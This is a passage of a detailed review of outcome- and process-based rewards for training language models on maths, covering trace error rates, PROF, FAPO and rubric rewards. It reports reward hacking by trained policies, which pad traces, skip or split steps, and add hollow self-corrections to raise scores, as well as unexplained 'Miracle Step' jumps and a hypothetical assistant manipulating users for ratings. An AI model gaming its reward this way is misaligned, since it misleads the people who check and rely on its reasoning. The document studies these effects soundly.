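| Supervised | None | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% | 68.8% |
| Supervised | Final-Answer RL | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% | 70.1% |
| Prompted | Final-Answer RL | ORM reranking | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% | 73.1% |
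| Prompted | ORM-RL | ORM reranking | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% | 81.5% |
| Supervised | None | ORM reranking | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% | 81.5% |
| Supervised | None | PRM reranking | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% | 82.9% |
| Supervised | Final-Answer RL | ORM reranking | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% | 82.6% |
| Supervised | ORM-RL | ORM reranking | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% | 84.3% |
| Supervised | PRM-RL | PRM reranking | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% | 83.8% |

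The first two rows show a well-known contrast between two systems that gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. The policy that learned from final answers had flawed steps behind 19.8% of its right answers, compared with 11.4% for the one that imitated human solutions. With 200 traces each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But if we count only the traces that both raters flagged, the rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters also saw a human-written reference solution, which may have made them more willing to approve traces in the same style.

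The contrast also doesn't show that Final-Answer RL damaged the reasoning. The raters never saw traces from the prompted policy before reinforcement learning, so the 19.8% trace error rate afterward could be an improvement. They did see traces from the supervised policy before and after, and its trace error rate went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change that Uesato and colleagues call statistically insignificant. Its accuracy rose, and soundness rose with it. A rule that discards wrong answers and doesn't change the mix of valid and flawed traces would have roughly this effect.

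### Reranking and the starting model

Reranking changed the trace error rate far more than most of the training did. For the policy with the supervised start and Final-Answer RL, it cut the rate from 12.1% to 3.7% without changing the policy. If 70 of the 96 samples reach the winning answer and 8 of those have a flawed step, a random choice among the 70 gives a flawed trace 11% of the time. A reranker picks a flawed trace only if it scores one of the 8 above all 62 sound ones.

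The starting model also affected trace error. With Final-Answer RL and ORM reranking, trace error was 12.4% when training started from a model prompted with five human solutions, and 3.7% when it started from a model fine-tuned on thousands of them.

These two effects account for much of what people attribute to rewarding steps. In a news report for the site Synced, for example, He (2022) credited process-based feedback with cutting the trace error rate from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% is the error rate of PaLM, a different and much larger model that was only prompted, with no such training. The table gives 3.4% for ORM-RL, which used a new base model and added imitation of human solutions, reinforcement learning and reranking. Its reward model was trained on final answers, not on steps.

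Uesato and colleagues contributed to the confusion. Their list of key results gives 12.4% as the best trace error rate for any model trained directly on final-answer correctness, and contrasts it with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Yet their own table gives 12.1% and 3.7% for Final-Answer RL from the supervised start. They evidently had only the prompted start in mind, and for that the figure is correct. Their results section and the workshop version, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, both attribute the 12.4% to the prompted policy with ORM reranking, and elsewhere they reserve "purely outcome-supervised" for policies without supervised fine-tuning. But the two methods being contrasted then differ in starting model as well as reward, and the difference in starting model is enough to explain the gap.

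### The step-rewarded policy against its closest rivals

PRM-RL should be compared with the other policies that had a supervised start and reranking. PRM-RL scored 3.8%, ORM-RL 3.4% and Final-Answer RL 3.7%. The supervised policy without reinforcement learning scored 3.5% when the same PRM reranked its outputs. The step-rewarded policy was therefore not measurably better than any of them. The largest gap, 0.4 points, is less than one trace in 200, and for ORM-RL the two raters never flagged the same trace.

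The experiment also couldn't have detected a fairly large benefit. If a step reward had halved a trace error rate of 3.7%, the researchers would have needed roughly 1,200 traces per system for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is about the number of right answers each system gave on the whole test set.

Reranking may also have hidden a difference between the policies. Once a reward model selects the best of 96 traces, a policy that usually reasons well can look the same as one that only occasionally does. Without reranking, when each policy wrote a single solution by always choosing the likeliest next token, the supervised policy got 41.1% of final answers wrong. Final-Answer RL reduced this to 35.0%, PRM-RL to 34.4% and ORM-RL to 31.2%. So the training did change the policies, but nobody rated the PRM-RL policy's steps in this setting or with majority voting, and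 those ratings would have been the most direct test of the reward.

This may also have been a weak test of step rewards. The PRM was trained on little human data, and Lightman and colleagues, who trained theirs on about 75,000 labelled solutions, attribute the similar final-answer results of the two methods in 2022 to that small scale. PRM-RL also needs at least one good candidate at every step. When Uesato and colleagues selected step by step at test time, all 96 candidates often made the same mistake, so even a perfect PRM would have had no good step to choose. Later researchers have used PRMs in GRPO, which can also make bad traces less likely. A 2026 study used GSM8K again, with a reward for matching the reference calculations.

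The reward clearly seems to matter in only one comparison, which involves no step labels. From the prompted start, and with ORM reranking in both cases, replacing Final-Answer RL with ORM-RL lowered the trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. Both policies learned from final answers alone, Final-Answer RL through an answer key and ORM-RL through a model trained to predict whether answers matched that key. However, the share of traces that both raters flagged was 2.1% with Final-Answer RL and 2.6% with ORM-RL, so the whole improvement is in traces that only one rater rejected. Those traces could contain subtle errors or just clumsy wording.

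### Outcome-trained models that track step labels

Surprisingly, the ORM improved reasoning steps even though it was trained only on answer labels. To find out why, Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with human step labels and with answer labels on 913 steps from 162 traces. The predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally and comparing.

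Some of this agreement would arise even if the ORM didn't check steps. Suppose a six-step trace first goes wrong at step 5 and ends in a wrong answer. The answer label is "incorrect" at all six steps, while the step label is "correct" for the first four. An ORM can't predict the mistake from the first two steps alone, so "correct" is a reasonable prediction at that point, and it matches the step label but not the answer label.

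The last step is a better test, because by then the ORM has the whole trace and the step and outcome labels differ only for false positives, which reach the right answer through flawed steps. The ORM's predictions still agreed more with the step labels, although the 162 traces can't have included many false positives. The reranking results also suggest that the ORM detects more than right answers. Raters looked only at traces with right answers, and for the supervised policy, ORM reranking cut the flawed share of these from 11.4% to 4.4%. An ORM that could only recognise right answers would have had no basis for ranking the sound traces higher.

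ORMs can also be too pessimistic about intermediate steps, according to *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), because good steps get a bad label when a later step is wrong.

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from this finding. An ORM can stand in for a PRM only if flawed steps rarely lead to right answers, which they thought was more often true in mathematics than in most fields. Flawed steps lead to right answers even less often in grade-school mathematics than in harder mathematics. In the ProcessBench sample from Zheng and colleagues, 3% of the flawed GSM8K traces had the right answer, compared with 34% of the flawed Omni-MATH traces.

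Later work on harder problems supports the warning, with one exception. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the intermediate steps of a trace with steps from other traces. The ORMs' predictions became much worse, which confirmed that they depend on the steps. But when the researchers tested reward models on the false positives in ProcessBench, most of which come from competition problems, the ORMs were better than the PRMs at predicting that the answers were right. They therefore passed more of the flawed traces, as they were trained to do. Used as a reward, such a model would do little to discourage false positives.

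Reranking also seems to help less on harder problems. The false positives that Wang, Yang and colleagues found on AIME problems persisted even after reranking with a 72-billion-parameter ORM.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) is the exception. Older methods that derive step scores from answer labels did poorly in its tests. One of them, AutoPSV, scored 63.6 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 34.8 on the Omni-MATH part, where 100 would mean locating the first error in every flawed trace and accepting every sound one. Fan and colleagues instead had a 4-billion-parameter model check each step in writing before predicting whether the final answer was right, and rewarded only that prediction. The model's average ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, and it reached 80.0 on Omni-MATH.

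They also derived a lower bound on how much the written check must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome D (whether the answer is right) before the model writes its check, when it has only its first impression R of the trace. The second depends on P_e, how often the final prediction is wrong. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even with the correct step labels Y, and false positives increase it. In ProcessBench, half the answers are right, so the outcome starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning whether a trace contains a flaw leaves about 0.11 bits on GSM8K and 0.70 bits on Omni-MATH. An answer label is therefore nearly as good as a step label on grade-school problems but much less informative at olympiad level. The bound is only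 a minimum, and the score of 80.0 on Omni-MATH shows that a model can do well even where the bound is low.

Outside mathematics, bad steps may help a model get a higher reward. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that earns higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score the manipulation highly.

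## Learned step checkers used as filters and penalties

In the 2022 experiment, a PRM chose each step that the policy learned from, and raters found flawed steps about as often as in comparable policies trained on answers. Two later methods keep the automatic answer check as the main reward and use a learned step checker more narrowly. PROF (process consistency filter; Ye and colleagues) uses PRM scores to choose the traces that GRPO trains on. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lowers the reward for right answers when a checker finds an error in the steps behind them. Both teams examined the trained policies' steps as well as their answers.

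### How PROF selects traces

For each problem, the policy writes 8 traces, twice as many as GRPO will train on. A 7-billion-parameter PRM scores every step, where a step is simply a line of the trace. The filter then computes a consistency score for each trace:

consistency = (mean step score − p) × r

Here r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty p is 10 if the trace has only one step or 30 or more, and 0 otherwise. A trace with a right answer ranks high if its step scores are high, and one with a wrong answer ranks high if they are low.

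The filter ranks right and wrong traces separately and discards the lowest in each list, leaving the two groups as equal in size as possible. If the policy writes n traces, GRPO trains on m, and there are Δ more right traces than wrong ones, the filter discards

min(n − m, ⌈(Δ + n − m)/2⌉)

right traces, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and takes the remaining discards from the wrong ones. Suppose 5 of the 8 traces are right. Then Δ is 2, and the filter discards 3 right traces and 1 wrong one:

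| Trace | Answer | Steps | Mean step score | Consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Kept |
| B | Right | 12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Kept |
| C | Right | 8 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Discarded |
| D | Right | 7 | 0.61 | 0.61 | Discarded |
| E | Right | 1 | 0.97 | −9.03 | Discarded |
| F | Wrong | 10 | 0.35 | −0.35 | Kept |
| G | Wrong | 8 | 0.55 | −0.55 | Kept |
| H | Wrong | 11 | 0.82 | −0.82 | Discarded |

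GRPO then gives A and B a score of +1 and F and G a score of −1. Trace D, which may be a false positive, gets no reward, but GRPO doesn't lower its probability as it would for a wrong answer. Trace H isn't penalized because most of its steps look sound. The PRM scores determine which traces are used in training but aren't part of the reward.

Averaging the step scores can hide a single false step. If nine steps score 0.97 and the tenth scores 0.10, the mean is 0.883, so this trace would outrank trace C in the table even if every step in C were sound. Ye and colleagues also tried ranking traces by their lowest step score, but kept the mean because its average final-answer accuracy was higher (51.7% compared with 50.9%). The lowest score might well be the better rule for removing false positives.

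The filter also has no effect on problems that the policy always answers correctly. If all 8 traces are right, the filter keeps the 4 with the highest step scores, but GRPO still gives each of them a score of zero. Wen and colleagues found that about 30% of right answers to these problems still had flawed reasoning late in training.

### What PROF changed in the steps

In the main comparison, which used the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 49.9% after GRPO and 51.7% after PROF. These accuracies are close enough to compare the two policies' steps meaningfully, although PROF had twice as many traces to choose from in training.

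Ye and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit traces that reached the right answer on the test problems. It found flawed reasoning in 8% of the GRPO policy's traces and 6% of the PROF policy's. If the difference is real, PROF reduced the share of these flawed traces by a quarter. Claude supplied no part of the reward, so training could not have taught the policy which errors Claude misses.

The published audit gives these percentages without the number of traces behind them, which leaves open whether the gap exceeds noise. With N traces from each policy, the standard error of the difference is

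√((0.08 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.94) / N) = √(0.13 / N).

The standard error of the gap between two policies is 3.6 percentage points with 100 traces per policy and 1.6 points with 500. A gap of 2 points reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance at about 1,250 traces per policy. More traces would be needed if the sample included several for the same problem, because those tend to share flaws. The audit therefore gives only weak evidence of an improvement.

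The audit prompt told Claude to count skipped steps as flaws, along with logical and arithmetic errors. In Ye and colleagues' example solutions, the PROF policy writes out its deductions, while the GRPO policy skips some of them. For a problem about a sum of divisors, PROF's solution finds the divisors and adds them up, while GRPO's omits the core of the argument. So the fall from 8% to 6% could come mostly from better-justified steps, with no change in how often a step is false. Both rates are also low enough that false positives could account for much of them if Claude wrongly flags even a few percent of sound traces.

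The 26.28% flaw rate that the same team reports before training comes from a separate sample of the base model's output, so it isn't a baseline for these numbers. In an earlier version of the paper, that experiment used 500 problems from the training set, and an older Claude model judged only the right-answer traces that the filter had discarded. Claude found flaws in 30.1% of them. The researchers took this as a sign that the filter picks out flawed traces, but they gave no rate for the traces it kept. Ding and colleagues found flaws in 20–40% of all right-answer traces from three models, including this base model. They used different problems and a different judge, but their figures raise the possibility that traces discarded at random would have been flawed nearly as often.

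Ye and colleagues also compared Monte Carlo step values on problems that both policies had solved, sampling 8 completions per step. The PROF policy's average step value was higher on every benchmark, by 9.2% on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, 11.1% on AIME 2024, 15.9% on OlympiadBench and 37.4% on Minerva Math.

They don't name the model that wrote the completions, and what the gap means depends on which model it was. If each policy completed its own traces, the values partly measure how good the policy is at finishing a solution. If one model completed both sets, the values measure how easily that model can continue from each policy's steps. Neither measures whether the steps are valid, because a completion can reach the right answer from a false step.

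The average also depends on how finely a policy divides its reasoning. A trace whose three steps have values of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 has a mean of 0.67. Splitting the last step into four lines, each with a value of 1, raises the mean to 0.83 without changing the argument. Training with PROF increases the number of steps, but gaps as large as 37.4% probably reflect more than finer division. They suggest that the PROF policy's partial solutions are easier to finish, which is a different benefit from having more valid steps.

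### What policies do when step scores enter the reward

PROF keeps PRM scores out of the reward because including them made training worse. Ye and colleagues trained a policy on a weighted average of the mean step score and the answer reward. Its average accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for answer-only GRPO. Its entropy fell quickly towards zero, meaning that it wrote nearly the same thing every time, and its traces kept growing longer with repetitive steps.

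Padding a trace with obvious steps can raise the reward because the reward is the mean of the step scores. Suppose a trace has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.8. Adding six restatements of obvious facts, each with a score of 0.99, raises the mean to 0.91 without removing the doubtful step.

If the step scores have enough weight, a padded wrong answer can earn a higher reward than a right one. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training with a weight of 0.8 on the mean step score and 0.2 on the answer. With these weights, a wrong trace with a mean step score of 0.95 earns 0.76, while a right trace with a mean of 0.6 earns 0.68. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.1 points lower with the combined reward than with GRPO on all three Qwen3 models they trained.

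The audit covered only the GRPO and PROF policies, so there is no flaw rate for the policy trained on the combined reward. In one printed example, that policy's solution is long-winded and gets a power wrong. A flaw rate for that policy would help show whether its padding came with more false steps or only with more words.

PROF ranks traces by the same mean, so padding can still help a correct trace pass the filter. The limit of 30 steps blocks the extreme cases, and a wrong trace never gets a higher reward than a correct one. But Ye and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of traces from which the filter picked 4. They attribute the fall to reward hacking, since the PRM has more influence when the filter picks from more traces.

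Ding and colleagues tried rewarding the share of a trace's steps that came before the first detected error. The policy learned to write only the steps it was very confident in and to skip the rest. Suppose a ten-step trace has a doubtful seventh step. The policy gets a reward of 0.6 if it includes the step and the checker rejects it, but 1 if it leaves the step out and the checker doesn't object to the gap. Skipping steps is worse for validity than padding, because the missing step is usually the one that a reader needs to check.

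Liu and colleagues saw a different response with their method, VPPO (verifiable prefix policy optimization). It uses a PRM only on wrong traces, to find the first error in each, and gives partial credit for everything before it. The policy began to split its steps. If a 200-word step has an error in its last line, none of its text earns credit, but if the same text is divided into ten steps, the first nine do. They fixed most of this by withholding credit from the last stretch of text before the error, so that extra small steps there earned nothing.

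Reward hacking was most severe when the PRM replaced the answer check. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used the product of a trace's step scores as the only reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way got 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO. In a separate run on hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. Wrong traces with high PRM scores tended to be longer, with recurring stock phrases. A 7-billion-parameter model scored only slightly lower with the PRM reward than with ordinary GRPO (92.0% against 92.3%), but its training updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far it could drift.

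Locally tidy reasoning can mislead a PRM even without deliberate padding. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a trace in which a model tried to maximise a fraction in four positive variables. The model assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Its well-organised steps still got a combined score of 0.736. The paper's method, PROGRS, subtracts the average score of the wrong traces for the same problem, here 0.643, so this trace gets a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting. Without the subtraction, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.9% to 67.8%.

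VPPO, VeriGate and PROGRS all improved average accuracy over answer-only training in their main experiments, but none of the three papers reports how often right answers had flawed steps. Agrawal and colleagues claim better reasoning quality because a second PRM scored their policy higher than the policy trained on PRM scores alone, but fewer than 2% of the answers in that test were right. VeriGate uses its PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong, and VPPO uses its PRM only on wrong traces, so both give a right answer with flawed steps the same reward as a sound solution. PROGRS adds step scores to the reward for right answers, which could discourage flawed steps in them, but Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured accuracy, length and training stability and did not test for this effect.

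### FAPO and the role of false positives in training

FAPO (flawed-aware policy optimization) acts directly on false positives, which are traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues first counted them on the training problems used for DAPO, with the open model Qwen3-32B as judge. False positives made up 20–40% of right-answer traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The answers are integers, so most of the flawed traces probably used a method that went wrong somewhere but still produced the right answer, rather than a guess.

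During answer-only training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose steadily, but the share of false positives stayed at about 30%. Wen and colleagues found that the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. Both findings can be true because, as a model improves, false positives on the harder problems it starts to solve can offset its gains in validity on easier ones.

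Ding and colleagues argue that false positives help early in training and do harm later. In their account, a policy that can't yet write a sound solution can still learn from false positives how to reach the answer, but continuing to reward them entrenches unreliable methods. Part of their evidence is that false positives are most common on problems the policy rarely gets right, which they treat as an early stage of learning. This evidence is weak, because false positives would be most common on hard problems even if they had no effect on learning.

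In a more informative training experiment, researchers gave false positives the same negative reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first than with answer-only training, but ended higher. That fits the claim, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the policy's steps improved.

### FAPO's detector and penalty

Qwen3-32B was too slow to check every trace during training, so the team trained a smaller detector from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They collected solutions with correct final answers from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, ran Qwen3-32B three times on each to find the first error, and kept only the solutions on which all three runs agreed. They then trained the detector with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether a solution was flawed and −1 for judging incorrectly. When it correctly flagged a flawed solution, they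 subtracted a fraction of a point based on how far its chosen step was from the labelled one. This reduces the reward for guessing "flawed" without finding the error.

On human-labeled ProcessBench solutions with right answers, the detector caught 91.4% of the false positives (those with flawed reasoning), and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model caught 97.9%, but only 69.4% of its flags were correct. The researchers observed that models that wrongly flag sound solutions often flag trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions.

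FAPO's process reward applies to the whole trace. A sound solution earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a right answer with a detected flaw earns 0. The group's mean reward is then the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. A false positive scores above zero in GRPO when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and below zero once sound solutions are more common:

| Group of 8 traces | Sound | False positive | Wrong |
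|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 1 sound, 3 false positives, 4 wrong | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| Later: 4 sound, 3 false positives, 1 wrong | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| All answers right: 5 sound, 3 false positives | +0.77 | −1.29 | none |

A false positive's score in GRPO changes because the policy's other traces improve, even though its reward stays the same, so nobody has to decide when the early stage ends.

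FAPO's advantage is clearest in the last row, where answer-only training and PROF both give every trace a score of zero. In the earlier shortcut example, training stopped with 33 valid traces and 67 shortcuts, all with the right answer. If the detector recognised the shortcut, FAPO would score the valid traces at about +1.42 and the shortcuts at −0.70, and training would continue. If all the traces used the shortcut, their rewards would again be equal and training would stop.

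A harsher penalty raised accuracy further. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1% with no penalty, 36.8% with the standard one and 39.6% with the harshest tested, which by the researchers' formula gave a false positive −1/3 instead of 0. False positives may therefore be less useful as stepping stones than the standard setting implies. Even at −1/3, they still end up with a score above zero when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions by more than two to one.

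### Fewer detected flaws after FAPO

Ding and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about steps. They trained Qwen2.5-32B once with answer-only GRPO rewards and once with FAPO. Qwen3-32B judged the traces that reached the right answer. The soundness figures below are calculated from the published accuracies and trace error rates, assuming both describe the same stage of training. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

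| Benchmark | Training | Accuracy | Trace error rate | Soundness | Flawed in human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Answer only | 38.9% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 4 of 20 |
| AIME 2024 | FAPO | 42.4% | 7.1% | 39.4% | 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | Answer only | 29.5% | 10.9% | 26.3% | 1 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | FAPO | 33.5% | 1.7% | 32.9% | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer only | 51.0% | 45.7% | 27.7% | 10 of 20 |
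| GPQA-Diamond | FAPO | 53.1% | 42.0% | 30.8% | 7 of 20 |

With FAPO, the trace error rate fell by more than half on AIME 2024 and by more than four fifths on AIME 2025. Accuracy was also a few points higher, but that is unlikely to explain the fall, since solving extra problems tends to raise the rate. PROF's reduction was smaller, at a quarter, which would make sense if penalising false positives works better than leaving them out of training. But nobody has compared the two methods on the same model with the same judge.

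On GPQA-Diamond the rate fell by only 3.7 points, and more than 40% of the policy's right answers still had detected flaws. The training problems were all mathematical, so what the policy learned about sound reasoning may not carry over to science questions. Multiple-choice questions also let a policy reach the right answer by elimination or guesswork.

The main weakness is that Qwen3-32B judged the result after also labelling the training data for the detector that supplied the penalty. If the judge tends to miss a certain kind of error, the detector probably learned to miss it too, and the policy could lower the measured rate just by shifting towards errors of that kind.

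The human check is the best protection against this. Across the three benchmarks, the researchers found flaws in 15 of 60 answer-only traces and 9 of 60 FAPO traces. The difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it could be due to chance, but FAPO had fewer flawed traces on each benchmark. On the two AIME sets, they found flaws in 2 of FAPO's 40 traces, which gives no sign that the policy had learned to fool the judge. However, the sample is small, and a true rate as high as 15% could plausibly produce this result.

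Some of the improvement may also come from the policy writing out fewer mistakes that it later corrects. Early in training, both policies often made mistakes and then corrected them. Ding and colleagues suggest that a right answer that depends on many such corrections can itself count as a kind of false positive, and they found that FAPO's traces became shorter as the policy moved towards solving problems directly. A judge has fewer chances to raise a false alarm in a short trace. If the judge also flags mistakes that the policy later corrected, a lower trace error rate partly reflects fewer written corrections.

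## Rubric rewards and unexplained jumps to the answer

FAPO's detector labels each right answer either flawed or sound, so a slip in a side calculation is penalized as much as an invented derivation. A *rubric*, a marking scheme for one problem, allows partial credit. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on rubric scores and another on final answers, then compared the kinds of flaws in the reasoning behind their right answers.

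### Six kinds of false positive

Their list of flaws comes from the policy that learned from final answers, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Four annotators read its right-answer solutions to competition problems and found six recurring types:

| Type of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from examples | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that it always is | 21 |
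| Harmless error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Unchecked precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, which happens not to matter | 34 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest possible one is | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Unexplained jump | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73, which is correct | 21 |

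The researchers call the unexplained jumps "Miracle Steps". One solution can contain several types of Miracle Step. In a problem about finding all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the policy tried two pairs and reached contradictions. It then wrote the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked this pair only for n = 1 and declared it a solution for every n. While arguing that no other pair works, it wrote f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, but this error did not affect the answer.

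A trace error rate counts all six error types equally, but some are more serious than others. One extra line would usually fix an unchecked precondition, but not an unexplained jump, because the steps before the jump don't lead to the answer.

### Answers without reasoning

To find out where the jumps come from, Mang and colleagues made the policy answer immediately, without reasoning. They collected 64 candidate answers per problem using beam search, which extends only the most probable partial outputs. The candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems with unexplained jumps and 63% of those with other false positives. If these two groups are about as large as the hand-labelled ones (21 and 110 cases), the 20-point gap is roughly twice its standard error.

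The researchers think that the policy probably memorised many of these answers in pretraining. They consider three other explanations and find each insufficient:

- The problems might be easy enough to solve without writing anything down. But the policy solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems in one attempt, even with written reasoning.
- The policy might be guessing blindly. But 64 different random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.
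- The policy might be making rough estimates from cues in the problem. But the right answer appeared about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions, as on AIME.

We can safely rule out random guessing as an explanation for the jumps. The case against the problems being easy is weaker, because some problems could be easy even if the average success rate is low, and the jumps may occur on those.

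Informed guessing seems more plausible than the researchers allow. They printed 13 of the 64 candidate answers to an AIME problem about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. Twelve of the 13 are multiples of 13, including the correct answer, 468. Another problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2,024 have a certain property. The candidates include 506, 1,012 and 1,518, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of 2,024, along with the correct answer, 809. In both cases, the model seems to have guessed from the numbers in the problem. The function problem is similarly ambiguous, since the model could have remembered f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 from a published solution or chosen them because they are one of the first pairs anyone would try.

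The higher rate for unexplained jumps also doesn't show whether the policy remembered the answers or guessed them. A jump counts as a false positive only if it reaches the right answer, so the policy must have had some way of finding that answer without deriving it. Problems the policy could not have seen would be a better test, but all four benchmarks were public before Qwen3 came out. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for memorisation is only correlational. They add, correctly, that an answer-only reward reinforces the shortcut whatever its source. But the source determines where the shortcut works, because skilled guessing can keep earning rewards on new problems, where a memorised answer is useless.

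### Leading models on 32 selected questions

Unexplained jumps and the other flaws also occur in much larger models. The researchers selected 32 questions that their small policy model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 each answered every question once, and human annotators checked the reasoning behind the correct answers. They found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

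The researchers chose questions on which a right answer is easier to reach than a valid argument, so these figures don't show how often reasoning traces contain errors in general. On one question, every model overlooked some of the possible orders of four points on a line. On another, Gemini and Claude computed terms of a sequence, found that one value recurred and asserted without proof that the sequence repeats. Many people would do the same in a timed competition that asks only for the answer. The high figure for o4-mini may also partly reflect how little it wrote, which the annotators said sometimes made its reasoning hard to assess fully.

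### From a rubric to a reward

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem. The instructions it received included a worked example, in which a student must prove that four points form a square. The student gets 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the necessary properties by calculation and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. Showing only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus that isn't a square. The rubric must accept any valid method and avoid vague terms such as "rigor" or "clear thinking". The instructions also target the six types of flaw, for example by requiring an explicit link between steps.

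Gemini then scored a large number of solutions against these rubrics. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10.

If Gemini gave a solution 5 points and the model predicted 8, the model received a reward of 0.7. The resulting rubric reward model reads the problem, the rubric and a trace, writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. The policy's reward is that score divided by 10.

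The rubric reward is a process reward because it depends on the reasoning, but it applies to the whole trace. Suppose two traces reach the right answer. One gives a complete derivation and scores 10 out of 10, while the other jumps to the answer and scores 4. An answer-only reward gives both 1, while the rubric reward gives them 1 and 0.4. Because these rewards differ, training can continue even when every answer is right, as with FAPO. But a reward of 0.4 doesn't show which step lost the points.

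The rubric model detected false positives better than two alternatives did. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.693. A 7-billion-parameter PRM scored about 0.38, and a Qwen3 model whose prompt described the six flaws scored about 0.55. Neither alternative had a rubric for the problem, so the comparison doesn't show that whole-trace scoring is better than step scoring. However, 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric model gave full marks were false positives, and a policy trained on those marks would not be penalized for the flaws in them.

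A rubric can also provide a reward for each step. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model match each rubric item to the step it concerns, so that the item's reward or penalty applies only to that step's tokens. They compared this with giving the whole trace one rubric score, using the same 8-billion-parameter base model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a separate LLM judge found a flawed step in 2 of 12 solutions with correct answers after whole-trace scoring and 0 of 14 after step scoring. This result favors step scoring, but if the two flawed solutions had fallen at random among the 26, both would have landed in the whole-trace group about 20% of the time. The researchers didn't run this check on a model rewarded only for its final answers.

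As a side effect, whole-trace scoring raised the average number of self-correction phrases per solution from 0.9 before training to 25.4, compared with 14.8 after step scoring. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to reward hacking, because rubrics can give credit for visible checking even when it achieves nothing.

### Rubric rewards against answer rewards

For their main comparison, Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same set of about 9,000 problems for 200 steps. Both runs used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which compares each reward with a learned prediction of it, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's mean. The settings were identical except for the reward. One copy received 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the other received its rubric score.

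Gemini then sorted the false positives on the test problems by type. The published counts include these four:

| Type of flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained jump | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Harmless error | 67 | 118 |

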